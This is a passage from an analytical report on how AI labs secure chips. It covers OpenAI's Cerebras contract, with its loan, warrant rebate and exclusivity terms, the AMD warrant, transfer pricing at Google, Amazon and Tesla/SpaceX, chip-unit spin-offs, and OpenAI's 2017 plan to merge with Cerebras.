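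| A packaging plant joins processors and memory | 85,000 | 70,000 finished chips, and unused packaging capacity |
| Celestica and Broadcom supply boards, racks and networking | 100,000 | 70,000 chips ready to install |
| Data centres provide space and power | 75 megawatts, enough for 60,000 | 60,000 working chips, and 10,000 in storage |

OpenAI ordered 100,000 chips but can use only 60,000. Neither more processors from TSMC nor a better design partner would raise that number. If memory makers supplied another 30,000 sets of memory stacks, packaging would limit output to 85,000 finished chips, but OpenAI could still use only 60,000 until another data center building was completed.

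Nvidia faces shortages at the same steps, but it can send finished chips to whichever customer has a data center ready. OpenAI has no plans to sell its own chip, Jalapeño, so any it couldn't install would sit in storage while newer chips came onto the market. To get the full benefit of its own chip, a lab has to reserve matching amounts of memory, packaging and powered data center space about as far ahead as it designs the chip.

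## Funding an outside chip company with orders, loans and share rights

A lab that designs its own chip has to find the memory, packaging and data centre space for it. The lab can instead leave that work to another chip company and help fund that company's growth. OpenAI has done this with Cerebras, a Californian firm that OpenAI's founders considered merging with in 2017.

Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, the disc that other companies cut into dozens of chips. The memory is on the wafer too, so data travels only a short distance. Cerebras says in the prospectus for its May 2026 share offering that the chip has 44 gigabytes of memory and more than 2,600 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B200. A model with a trillion four-bit weights would need at least 12 wafers, but it could answer very quickly. The chip also doesn't use high-bandwidth memory, which limits production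 of most other accelerators.

### What each side gives and gets

A lab has six main ways to back a chip company that it does not own.

| Tool | What the lab gets | What the supplier gets | Who bears a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitment | A reserved share of the supplier's output | Future revenue it can show to banks and investors | The lab if it no longer needs the chips; the supplier if it delivers late |
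| Prepayment | An earlier place in the queue, often at a lower price | Cash for wafers and parts before delivery | The lab, which may lose the money if the supplier collapses |
| Loan | Interest, and often a claim on the supplier's assets | Cash that it has to pay back | The supplier first; the lab if those assets don't cover the debt |
| Warrant | A share in any rise in the supplier's value | A large order without a cut in its prices | The supplier's other shareholders, who own less of it; the lab if the shares fall |
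| Exclusivity | A chip that some of its rivals can't buy | Usually a bigger order in return | The supplier, which turns customers away |
| A say over design | A chip closer to its own needs | Early knowledge of future models | The supplier if nobody else wants the chip; the lab if it predicted its needs badly |

Prepayments helped Cerebras grow before its deal with OpenAI. Its customer deposits rose by $640 million in 2024, more than twice its revenue for the year. Most of the money came from Abu Dhabi, where the technology group G42 and an AI university provided 86% of Cerebras's revenue in 2025.

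### The OpenAI–Cerebras contract

OpenAI's December 2025 contract with Cerebras uses orders, loans and share rights in some form. OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity, which Cerebras has to install in stages between 2026 and 2028. This capacity equals about 40% of the power OpenAI's fleet drew at the end of 2025. Each stage runs for three or four years, and OpenAI can extend it to five. OpenAI also has an option on another 1.25 gigawatts by the end of 2030, which would bring the total to 2 gigawatts.

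In its prospectus, Cerebras values its deal with OpenAI at more than $20 billion for 750 megawatts of computing capacity. *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”* (杨) gives $10 billion for the same capacity. The prospectus figure is more reliable because a company can be sued for errors in its prospectus.

OpenAI's contract with Cerebras is "take-or-pay", so OpenAI owes the fees even if it leaves the systems idle. It also reimburses some of the data centre costs. Cerebras has to meet a series of deadlines, each requiring a minimum amount of capacity across a set number of data centres. If it misses them, or if the service fails too often, OpenAI can cancel part or all of the agreement. OpenAI therefore bears the risk that demand for its products falls, while Cerebras bears the risk of late chips and unfinished buildings.

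Cerebras is poorly placed to guarantee delivery because it generally has no long-term capacity commitments from its suppliers and buys some components from a single source. OpenAI has shifted the job of securing wafers to Cerebras, a much smaller company that has to compete with Nvidia for them.

Cerebras also carries much of the risk after the contract ends. In March 2026 it signed a ten-year lease on a Canadian data centre, with minimum payments of about $2.2 billion. OpenAI's commitments last five years at most. If Cerebras uses a building on a ten-year lease to serve OpenAI, it may have to find another customer for the second half of the lease.

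OpenAI's loan to Cerebras is more unusual than its order. In January 2026 it lent Cerebras about $1 billion at 6% interest, secured on assets. After delivering the first 250 megawatts, Cerebras repays the loan in equal instalments over three years, and must finish by the end of 2032. It can repay in cash or in kind, with computing capacity, hardware and services, and OpenAI waives the interest on anything repaid in kind.

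If all goes well, the loan is in effect an interest-free prepayment. If the contract ends for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to return the full balance at once, with interest, and OpenAI can take control of the account that holds the money. This gives OpenAI better protection than an ordinary prepayment. Early repayment was also a strong threat while Cerebras was private. Its share offering then raised about $5.4 billion, so a sudden demand for $1 billion would now hurt Cerebras but probably not ruin it.

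OpenAI's loan to Cerebras is close to the $1 billion that an ambitious chip might cost to develop. OpenAI has a good chance of recovering the loan even if Cerebras disappoints, whereas a lab that spends that much on its own design can't get the money back if the chip fails.

The exclusivity clause stops Cerebras from selling certain products and services to "certain named competitors" of OpenAI, or from working with them. Cerebras warns investors in its prospectus that it may lose business with leading technology companies as a result. It also warns that OpenAI may buy more of its computing from Cerebras's competitors, so OpenAI seems to have accepted no similar limit. The restriction is valuable to OpenAI only while Cerebras's speed is hard to match. It also makes OpenAI harder for Cerebras to replace if the relationship ends.

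### The warrant as a rebate

The warrant lets OpenAI buy up to 33,445,026 non-voting Cerebras shares at $0.00001 each, or about $334 in total, but OpenAI has to earn that right in stages.

| Condition | Shares earned |
|---|---|
| OpenAI makes the $1 billion loan | 4,459,337 |
| Cerebras's average market value over 30 days exceeds $40 billion, or OpenAI pays certain fees | 5,574,171 |
| Cerebras delivers capacity, in stages up to the full 2 gigawatts | 23,411,518 |

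In July 2026 OpenAI exercised the warrant for 10,033,508 shares, which gave it about 4.2% of Cerebras. That number equals the sum of the first two rows, so none of the shares depended on Cerebras delivering any capacity. The second condition was probably met through the market value test. Cerebras was worth $39.8 billion at the offer price of $185 a share, just below the threshold, but 杨 reports that it began trading at close to $95 billion.

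The loan cost Cerebras little in cash, but the loan alone earned OpenAI $366 million in shares, which Cerebras valued at $82.02 each when it granted the warrant. That is about six years of interest on $1 billion at 6%.

Accountants treat a warrant like this as a discount. OpenAI pays its invoices in full, but Cerebras deducts the value of the warrant from the revenue it reports. The size of the rebate is the value of the shares divided by the spending needed to earn them:

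rebate = (shares earned × share price) / spending

The spending is uncertain because Cerebras has given no price for the optional capacity. If it costs the same per megawatt as the first 750, the full 2 gigawatts would cost about $53 billion. Assuming OpenAI earns the delivery shares in proportion to power, the first 750 megawatts would bring it about 8.8 million shares, for a total of 18.8 million with those it already has.

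| Share price | Exercised shares (10.0 million), against $20 billion | All shares for 750 megawatts (18.8 million), against $20 billion | Whole warrant (33.4 million), against $53 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $82.02 (value when granted) | $0.8 billion, 4% | $1.5 billion, 8% | $2.7 billion, 5% |
| $99.56 (close on 30 November 2026) | $1.0 billion, 5% | $1.9 billion, 9% | $3.3 billion, 6% |
| $185 (offer price) | $1.9 billion, 9% | $3.5 billion, 17% | $6.2 billion, 12% |

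These percentages are slightly too high if the contract is worth much more than $20 billion. They would be about twice as high if the $10 billion figure were correct.

The rebate on the first 750 megawatts is larger than the rebate on the whole 2 gigawatts because OpenAI received so many shares early. If OpenAI bought another 100 megawatts, it would spend about $2.7 billion and earn about 1.2 million shares, worth $117 million at the late November price, which is a discount of only about 4%. OpenAI keeps the shares it has already exercised whatever it buys next, so they give it no reason to choose Cerebras again.

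The value of a discount also depends on the original price. With each stage lasting three to four years, $20 billion for 750 megawatts comes to between $6.7 billion and $8.9 billion a year per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that owning a gigawatt of Nvidia systems costs about $8.5 billion a year. Cerebras therefore seems to charge about as much per gigawatt as OpenAI would pay to own Nvidia hardware, although the two figures may count electricity and building costs differently. Whether this is good value depends on how many tokens each system produces and how much users will pay for speed.

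Cerebras's other shareholders pay for the rebate. If OpenAI earned every share, it would own about 13% of the company, based on the number of shares after the offering. The other shareholders had good reason to accept this. Investors paid $36.23 a share in September 2025 and $89.02 in January 2026, soon after the OpenAI contract. That increase was worth roughly $9 billion to existing holders, more than three times the value of the whole warrant when Cerebras granted it. The increase may partly reflect general enthusiasm for AI chips, but a $20 billion order must have helped a company with revenue of $510 million.

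Amazon got much less generous terms a few months later. Its cloud business signed a term sheet to put Cerebras systems in its data centres, with a warrant to buy up to 2.7 million Cerebras shares at $100 each. At the closing price on 30 November, Amazon would have lost money by exercising the warrant, while OpenAI's Cerebras shares were still worth almost their full market price.

### The AMD warrant

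OpenAI has a larger warrant from AMD. Under a deal announced in October 2025, OpenAI plans to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs and can earn the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, at one cent each. The first portion depends on the first gigawatt. Later portions depend on further purchases and on AMD's share price, which must reach $600 for the last one.

At about $165, AMD's share price just before the announcement, 160 million shares were worth $26 billion. If AMD charged $25 billion a gigawatt, the 6 gigawatts would cost $150 billion and the shares would amount to a rebate of almost 18%. But OpenAI could not have earned all the shares with AMD's stock at $165. At $600 a share, they would be worth $96 billion, or 64% of the bill.

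AMD's existing shareholders would by then own shares worth more than three times as much as before the deal, which makes the 64% figure less extraordinary than it looks. AMD's shares also rose by almost a quarter on the day of the announcement, adding more than $60 billion to the company's market value.

The price targets give AMD's shareholders better protection than Cerebras's have. Most of the Cerebras warrant depends on deliveries alone, so OpenAI can earn those shares even while Cerebras's share price is falling. AMD also sold billions of dollars' worth of chips to other customers before its deal with OpenAI, so it could survive losing OpenAI's order much more easily than Cerebras could.

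### One customer and a falling share price

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced an "Ultrafast" mode for its model GPT-6.1 Sol and ran it on Nvidia GPUs. Investors had expected Cerebras to get this kind of work. Cerebras's shares fell 20% in a week, to their lowest level since the company listed, according to 杨. That Friday, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and an early personal investor in Cerebras, wrote on X that Cerebras was a "close partner" and that OpenAI was still working with it on speed. The shares rose by more than 10% at one point the following Monday.

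Neither the product nor the post changed what OpenAI owed under the contract. Analysts at Citi did not change their forecasts of Cerebras's revenue up to 2028. They argued that it was too early to draw conclusions, because labs usually launch new models on their in-house chips and move them to outside systems later. The fall in Cerebras's share price more likely reflected investors' doubts about the years after 2028. They had probably counted on OpenAI taking up its option and renewing the first contracts, and Ultrafast was a sign that Nvidia might get some of that work.

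OpenAI was only one reason for the weak share price. *Shares of AI chipmaker Cerebras sink following first earnings report* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a fall in June. The shares fell again in August, although SiliconANGLE's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems' stock plunges, despite posting solid earnings and guidance* (2026) described the results as solid. By the end of November the shares were about 46% below the offer price.

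On 1 December Cerebras and Nvidia announced a partnership in which Nvidia's systems will process prompts and Cerebras's will generate the output. Cerebras shares rose by more than 19%, according to Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026). Four days later, Prior argued in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* (2026) that one customer relationship was moving the shares more than any technology partnership announced that month.

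The contract's size explains why. Once all 750 megawatts are running, OpenAI's payments should reach $5 billion to $6.7 billion a year, at least ten times Cerebras's total revenue in 2025. Sacra's *Cerebras* reports revenue of $180 million for the second quarter of 2026 and a Morgan Stanley forecast of $8 billion for 2028, driven mainly by OpenAI. Cerebras used to depend on two customers in Abu Dhabi and now depends on OpenAI. This reverses the hold-up problem, because the supplier has now invested heavily in serving a single buyer.

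The risk to OpenAI is much smaller. A 20% fall from the late November share price would cost it about $200 million on the shares it has acquired by exercising its warrant, or 1% of what it has committed to spend on Cerebras systems. If Nvidia's chips served Ultrafast users even slightly better or more cheaply, OpenAI would have been right to ignore its shareholding. The warrant gives OpenAI a reason to want Cerebras to succeed, but it is too small to determine which chip OpenAI uses.

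OpenAI can nevertheless change the value of its shares in the chip company. It knows before other investors which chips will run its next product and whether it plans to use its option, and securities law restricts trading on important information like this. If OpenAI sold shares shortly before announcing a move to another supplier, it could face serious legal trouble. It can reduce this risk by scheduling sales well in advance, or by keeping the people who choose chips out of decisions about the shares. Public statements create a related problem, because a reassuring post about the supplier by OpenAI's chief executive can add $100 million to the value of those shares.

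The shares are also a poor financial reserve. If OpenAI ran short of money and cut its orders, Cerebras's shares would probably collapse just when OpenAI most wanted to sell them. A lower price per megawatt would have been worth less than the shares if Cerebras prospered, but OpenAI could have relied on it. A lab that can't easily raise cash should prefer the lower price.

### How far a lab can steer an outside company

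OpenAI's shares give it no control over Cerebras. They carry no votes while OpenAI holds them, and they become ordinary shares with one vote each if OpenAI transfers them. Cerebras's founders, employees and early investors hold shares with 20 votes each, which had about 99% of the voting power after the offering. No shareholder has a special right to choose directors. OpenAI's influence comes from its contract and from the orders it might place later.

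Greg Brockman has described how little influence a lab may have over chip companies without a large order. In an October 2025 episode of the OpenAI podcast about the Broadcom partnership, he recalled giving several companies with unusual chip designs a lot of feedback about where models were heading. Many of them didn't listen. He was frustrated that he could see what was needed but could only try to influence other companies' plans, and he gave this as a reason for OpenAI to design a chip itself.

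Brockman gave only OpenAI's side of the story, and he was explaining why the company had chosen another route. The startups may have had good reasons to ignore OpenAI's advice, since a new chip takes years to design, they had other customers, and OpenAI's predictions could have been wrong. OpenAI's late requests had already helped to delay Microsoft's Maia chip. Brockman's account is still useful evidence that good advice is not enough to change another company's chip.

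OpenAI has much more to offer now. Two months after the podcast, it signed the Cerebras contract, which includes joint engineering work. In their letter to investors, Cerebras's founders say that the two companies will "co-design future models for future Cerebras hardware". That wording leaves open how much each side will adapt. Cerebras has built three generations of chips that each use a whole wafer, and it is unlikely to abandon that design because a customer asks. It could add memory or change how wafers communicate, but OpenAI may also have to adapt some of its models to the chip.

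Cerebras also remains free to choose partners in its own interest. Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* describes a similar arrangement with Amazon, in which Trainium chips process the prompt and Cerebras systems generate the answer. OpenAI helped finance Cerebras as an alternative to Nvidia, and the two chip companies will now work together under the Nvidia deal. OpenAI uses both companies' chips and may well benefit from the combination. But Cerebras gives OpenAI less leverage in negotiations with Nvidia if Nvidia also gains when customers choose Cerebras.

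OpenAI lacks this control, but it avoids most of the work of developing and running the chips. Cerebras spent $243 million on research and development in 2025 and had accumulated losses of $905 million by the end of that year, after almost a decade of trying to make whole-wafer chips work. It also writes the software that translates models for its chip, and it runs the data centres. OpenAI's engineers still have to test their models on another kind of hardware and investigate any faults.

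OpenAI also got results sooner from Cerebras than from its own chip. By May 2026, five months after signing the contract, Cerebras was running Codex-Spark, a fast version of OpenAI's coding assistant. OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, will have taken about three and a half years to reach large-scale production. Futurum Group takes Codex-Spark as evidence that OpenAI will need all the capacity it has ordered, though the choice of Nvidia for Ultrafast weakens that argument.

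Backing an outside company makes most sense when its existing chip does something the lab needs. It's a poor way to get a chip that nobody has yet agreed to build. OpenAI's experience fits this pattern, as it bought fast computing from Cerebras and designed a more general inference chip with Broadcom.

The two chips may compete for the same work. Jalapeño is also designed for quick responses, and OpenAI expects to have it in large numbers before it has to decide on all of Cerebras's optional capacity. If OpenAI let the whole option lapse, it would give up about 14.6 million shares, worth $1.5 billion at the late November price, and avoid spending about $33 billion. That would be worthwhile even if Jalapeño were only slightly cheaper for the same work.

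## Chip units owned by a parent, a sister company or a spun-off firm

OpenAI has to bargain with Cerebras because it doesn't control the company. Other labs get chips from a business owned by their parent company, a large investor or the person who controls the lab. These ties can make cooperation easier, but the owner may set a price that favors its own interests over those of the lab or the chip unit.

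### Why the internal price matters

A transfer price is what one part of a business group charges another. Suppose a chip unit sells chips to a lab for D dollars less than an outside customer would pay. The owner gains through its share of the lab, b, and loses through its share of the chip unit, s:

owner's gain = (b − s) × D

If a parent owns all of both the lab and the chip unit, a discount on the lab's chips only moves money between two companies it owns. But if someone owns 40% of the lab and 20% of the chip unit, a $1 billion discount gains that person $400 million through the lab and loses them $200 million through the chip unit. The chip unit's other shareholders lose $800 million. This calculation leaves out taxes and assumes the price doesn't change how many chips the lab uses.

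| Ownership | Who sets the price | Who gets scarce chips first | Whose shareholders can object | Owner's gain from a $1 discount to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parent owns the lab and the chip unit (Google) | The parent's managers | Whichever division the managers favour, once they have met outside contracts | The parent's, but only to the overall result | Nothing |
| An investor in the lab owns the chip unit (Amazon and Anthropic) | The two companies, by contract | The lab, up to the amount in its contract | Both companies' | A loss of at least $0.88 |
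| One person controls both companies (Tesla and SpaceX) | The two companies, with review by independent directors | In practice, whichever company that person favours | Those of the company that gets the worse deal | $0.20 with the invented shares above |
| A parent has sold 40% of its chip unit to outside investors | The parent and the chip firm, by contract | Usually the parent | The chip firm's outside investors | $0.40 |

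### Google, DeepMind and the TPU

Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns both the TPU and DeepMind. DeepMind has no outside shareholders who could complain about its share of the chips. Alphabet's shareholders could complain that the company as a whole uses its chips badly, but courts rarely overrule managers on such decisions.

The transfer price still affects how well Google uses its chips. By the SemiAnalysis estimates used earlier, an Ironwood TPU costs Google about $1.03 an hour, and Anthropic would pay about $1.60 to rent one. If Google charged DeepMind $1.03, DeepMind would have reason to use the chip for work worth $1.20 an hour, even though Google could rent it out for $1.60. The difference between cost and rent is about $5,000 per chip per year, or $5 billion for a million chips. Google should therefore charge DeepMind something close to the outside price, or have senior managers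 ration the chips. Alphabet doesn't appear to have published its method.

This choice has become harder as Google supplies more of DeepMind's competitors. In July 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) described the TPU's change from a cloud service into a hardware business, though Google was still keeping most of the chips for itself. In September, Google Cloud's head, Thomas Kurian, told investors that its TPU sales business was twice the size of the nearest rival cloud company's, according to *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (ServerNews, 2026).

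Oracle will offer Google's eighth-generation TPUs in its own cloud from 2027. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Google’s TPU Moment*, describes this as a first for a major cloud company other than Google. Oracle is buying two types of the chip, one for training and one for inference. OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs and has advertised for an engineer to lead work on making its frontier models run well on them.

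Anthropic is a much larger customer. Parekh counts about $400 billion of possible Anthropic spending linked to TPUs, roughly half of its total computing commitments. But that total includes $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic only estimates it could spend between 2028 and 2031, and $114.5 billion for Google Cloud, some of which may be spent on things other than TPUs. The clearest commitment to TPUs is $161.2 billion of five-year leases through Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips.

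Google doesn't always own the TPUs that Anthropic uses. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, in which a company set up for the purpose buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Google can't take those chips back for DeepMind if supplies run short, but it still decides who gets the next ones.

Broadcom also finances part of Anthropic's computing. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash for equipment rent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.3 billion in three years. The rate rises to 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a breach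 period. Anthropic can get TPUs before it has the cash for them, but it may later owe a great deal to a company it also needs for new chips.

Google accepts these conflicts because outside customers bring in a lot of money. Parekh reports that Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating profit rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion. Alphabet said TPU system sales contributed meaningfully to the growth but gave no figure. Large outside orders also give Google more bargaining power with TSMC and the memory makers. That could leave DeepMind with more chips in the long run but fewer during a shortage.

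### Amazon, Trainium and Anthropic

Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, designs Trainium, and Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest investors. The two companies set prices by contract. In April 2026, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years, in a deal that covers Trainium chips and up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Augment reports that Amazon invested $5 billion immediately, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and promised up to $20 billion more if the companies reached commercial milestones.

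By October, Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), so it had apparently paid another $5 billion since the April deal. Part of Amazon's funding depends on how much computing capacity arrives, though Anthropic has blacked out the amounts in the published contracts. This gives both companies a reason to install Trainium quickly and makes Amazon's investment partly a way to win orders for its own chip.

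Like Nvidia's stake in OpenAI, Amazon's shares in Anthropic do little to keep prices down. Rijo reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, so Amazon would still gain at least 88 cents from every extra dollar it charged Anthropic. Anthropic's ability to use other chips protects it better from high prices.

Amazon also has little power to make Anthropic choose Trainium. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share offering, says strategic business partners are the main holders of its non-voting shares. These partners probably include Amazon and Google. A trust with no financial interest in the company generally elects most of the directors, and one share held by the founders' company will carry 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Amazon's influence comes mainly from the chips and money it can offer.

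Anthropic's influence over Trainium is limited in a similar way. Anthropic is the chip's largest outside customer, so Amazon has good reason to listen when it asks for more memory or a different network. But Amazon owns the design and can sell any improvement to other labs. Parekh lists Amazon's chips among those OpenAI uses, so a feature Amazon adds for Anthropic could also help its main competitor. クラウド Watch's *GoogleとAWSがカスタムAIチップの提供を拡大 NVIDIA一強は崩れるか* (2026) describes Amazon and Google as expanding the supply of their chips, which makes it more likely that competitors will benefit.

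Anthropic's shareholders could complain that it overpaid Amazon, one of its investors, and Amazon's could complain that it sold computing too cheaply to support its investment. Both groups have little information for judging the deal, because the published contracts give large totals but Anthropic has blacked out the price of each pod (a connected group of chips).

### Tesla, SpaceX and Terafab

Elon Musk runs both Tesla, which designs chips for cars and robots, and SpaceX, which absorbed his AI lab, xAI, in February 2026. The two companies have different shareholders. Musk controls 85% of the votes at SpaceX, according to Semafor, but Tesla owns less than 1% of it. If Tesla undercharged SpaceX by $1 billion, Tesla would get back less than $10 million through its SpaceX shares.

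Most of Tesla's trade with SpaceX and xAI so far has been in batteries. Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026) reports that in 2025 xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla, mainly large batteries for its data centres, and SpaceX bought another $144 million. In the first nine months of 2026, Tesla recorded $626 million of revenue from SpaceX. At the end of September, SpaceX owed Tesla $729 million, mostly for batteries that Tesla had not yet delivered, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Reports $729 Million in SpaceX Receivables as Directors Review Ties* (2026).

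Tesla sells similar batteries to other customers, so directors can check whether SpaceX pays a normal price. Chip prices will be harder to judge. SpaceX expects Macrohard, a planned system of AI agents, to run partly on Tesla's next processors, according to its prospectus as quoted by Electrek. Tesla doesn't sell those processors to other AI labs, so directors have no outside price to compare.

Tesla and SpaceX plan to build Terafab, a factory where they would make their own processors and memory, which is a much bigger undertaking than designing a chip. *Inside Terafab* (Yu, 2026) describes it as a way to secure enough computing for Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. In April, an analyst asked Musk whether he also wanted to avoid paying suppliers' profits. Musk replied that Terafab was not a way to gain leverage over suppliers and that he saw no other way to get enough chips.

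On the same call, Musk said Tesla would build a research factory for about $3 billion, able to process a few thousand wafers a month, while SpaceX would take on the first phase of the full-size factory (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). The companies plan to use an Intel manufacturing process. Musk said both boards had to approve any dealings between the companies and that reviews by independent directors took time.

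A month later, SpaceX told investors that it had only a general framework with Tesla. The companies had not settled the financial terms, the ownership of inventions or how long they would work together, and neither Tesla nor Intel had to stay in the project. In August, the companies announced that they would jointly spend $16.8 billion on the first phase, according to Prior (2026). That is many times the roughly $1 billion that one ambitious chip might cost to develop.

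Who owns the inventions could matter as much as the price of the chips. If SpaceX got half the value of Tesla's $3 billion research factory for free, Tesla's shareholders would give away $1.5 billion and recover less than $15 million through Tesla's SpaceX shares. The transfer could also go the other way, if SpaceX paid for the large factory and Tesla bought chips from it at cost.

SpaceX and Tesla also have not published any rule for sharing scarce chips. SpaceX needs them badly because, according to Moneywise, it has no long-term contracts with direct chip suppliers. Tesla needs them for its robots and training clusters. As chief executive, Musk has the most influence over both companies, so he could favour either one before independent directors had time to review the decision.

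SpaceX's shareholders would find it hard to stop Musk. The company's charter lets him run businesses that compete directly with it, as Fortune (2026) reports, and he has no duty to bring new opportunities to SpaceX first. The company's rules also send most disputes to a Texas business court or to arbitration and bar class actions. A shareholder apparently needs 3% of the shares to sue on the company's behalf. At the $1.7 trillion valuation that SpaceX was reportedly seeking in May, that stake would be worth about $51 billion.

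Tesla's shareholders have more reason to complain if SpaceX gets the better deal, because Musk has much less voting control at Tesla than at SpaceX. Their main protection is a board willing to refuse him, but some of its members have ties to both companies. Lambert (2026) points out in *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger* that the head of Tesla's pay committee also sits on SpaceX's board. Musk also had share awards from Tesla that would pay out quickly after a merger.

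A merger would have ended most of the conflict over Terafab, because the same shareholders would have owned both companies. But the companies first had to agree on each one's value, which raised the same conflict on a far larger scale. On 7 December 2026, Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2026) announced that the talks had ended because special committees from the two boards could not agree on valuation and other terms. Tesla's shares fell 8.7%, according to Inquisitr's *Tesla shares fall 8.7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX merger talks end* (2026).

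The failure is some evidence that independent directors can resist a deal between two companies that Musk leads. Tesla had asked its special committee to consider closer ties with SpaceX in general, not only a merger, but has now dissolved the committee. Another group of independent directors will therefore have to judge any terms for the Terafab factory.

### Selling part of a chip unit

A parent can also turn its chip unit into a separate firm and sell some of the shares to outside investors. The Chinese chip units most often linked with this route are Baidu's Kunlunxin and Alibaba's T-Head. Both parents also develop AI models, so each would probably be one of its chip firm's largest customers as well as its main owner.

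A parent has an incentive to overpay its chip unit before selling shares in it and to underpay afterward. If it pays the unit $100 million above the market price in the year before the offering, this costs it nothing, because it still owns the whole unit. If investors value the unit at 20 times its profit, the extra profit raises the valuation by $2 billion, and a parent selling 40% of the shares collects another $800 million. After the sale, the parent gains 40 cents from each dollar it cuts from its payments to the unit, because the new shareholders bear 40% of the lost profit.

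Investors therefore need to know how much of the firm's revenue comes from its parent and whether other customers pay similar prices. A firm that makes 80% of its sales to its parent may look profitable only because the parent chooses to pay high prices. A long contract with a published pricing formula would help, as would a rule that only directors without ties to the parent can approve changes to the contract.

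Scarce chips cause a similar conflict. The parent wants the firm to supply the parent's lab first, while outside investors want it to sell to whoever pays most. Giving the parent a permanent right to the first chips may deter other customers from designing their software around the product, but without that right the parent loses one of the main benefits of owning a chip unit.

### What separation solves and what it makes worse

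Separating the chip unit helps most when the parent needs money. A chip firm with its own shares can pay for new designs without taking cash from the lab, as Cerebras did when it raised $5.4 billion. Alphabet has much less need for outside money. It spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so it can easily pay for the next TPU.

A separate firm might also attract customers who would rather not buy from a competitor. Google's experience suggests this advantage is smaller than one might expect, since Anthropic already uses its TPUs and OpenAI plans to. But both companies made these decisions during a severe shortage, and they may care more about who owns a supplier once they can choose freely.

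Clearer accounts are a more dependable benefit. A listed chip firm has to report its revenue and its dealings with its parent, while Alphabet can describe TPU sales as meaningful without giving a number. But US rules let companies black out contract terms that they consider confidential and unimportant to investors, and Anthropic used those rules to hide its chip prices.

But separation also turns an internal price into a real transfer of money between different shareholders, and it divides the loyalty of directors and managers with ties to both companies. An engineer who once worked only for the parent's lab may now earn more by helping a competing lab, especially if that lab places a larger order.

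The lab's plans may leak too. To help design a chip due in three years, a lab must explain how much memory its future models will need, how precise their numbers must be and whether it expects to spend more on training or inference. A competitor could learn a lot from this. The chip firm can assign a separate team to each customer, but if it adds a feature for one lab and sells the same chip to everyone, the other customers will see it.

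Labs face some of this risk even without a spin-off, because Broadcom works on accelerators for several competing companies. A customer can reduce the risk by writing its own software, as OpenAI seems to intend with TPUs. Google would still learn how many chips OpenAI wanted and whether it had chosen the training or the inference version.

A lab in OpenAI's position has little reason to separate its chip unit at present. OpenAI expects to need every Jalapeño chip it can get, so it has none to offer outside customers, and Broadcom already provides much of the engineering that a larger chip firm would need. Separation would mainly bring in outside money, but the new investors would have a say in what OpenAI pays for its own design and would want the firm to sell chips to OpenAI's competitors.

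## Chip projects under a nonprofit parent

OpenAI's founders first considered owning a chip company in 2017, when OpenAI was a charity with no shareholders. Their emails record an early disagreement about whether a chip company should belong to the charity or to an ordinary business. The emails became public mainly through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a judge dismissed in 2026 after a jury sided with the company, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

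### The plan to merge with Cerebras

In June 2017 OpenAI was training software to play the video game Dota 2. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led its research, told Musk that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within one or two months.

Sutskever gave his reasons in an email of 12 July, which OpenAI (2024) has published. He wrote that breakthroughs in AI had usually come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of experiments that take longer. A lab with faster hardware could therefore try bigger models in the same time. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, had about 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million a year to run.

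That would still leave OpenAI far behind, so Sutskever also wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". Someone whose name OpenAI redacted from the email had offered to build a four-chip card in two years, which could put OpenAI almost level with Google. Sutskever thought Cerebras's design was much better. He wrote that if the company's claims were real, exclusive access to its chips would put OpenAI far ahead of everyone.

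The next day, Greg Brockman and Musk discussed a "reverse merger," in which the business formally taken over ends up running the combined company. Brockman didn't explain in his notes how this would have worked with Cerebras. They then discussed OpenAI's own structure, and by Brockman's account Musk said that a nonprofit had been right at first but might not be any longer.

A week later, Sutskever listed OpenAI's next tasks in an update to Musk, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The tasks included designing a for-profit structure and negotiating merger terms with Cerebras. On 21 July, Brockman proposed that OpenAI stay a research nonprofit until the end of 2017 and then become a for-profit that combined AI research and hardware.

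Hardware was therefore one of the original reasons for a for-profit OpenAI, though the founders also needed money for salaries and a data centre. Shivon Zilis, who passed messages between Musk and the others, wrote in August that Brockman and Sutskever expected the data centre alone to cost $100 million. The two men were confident they could build the software but not the hardware, which they hoped Musk would help with.

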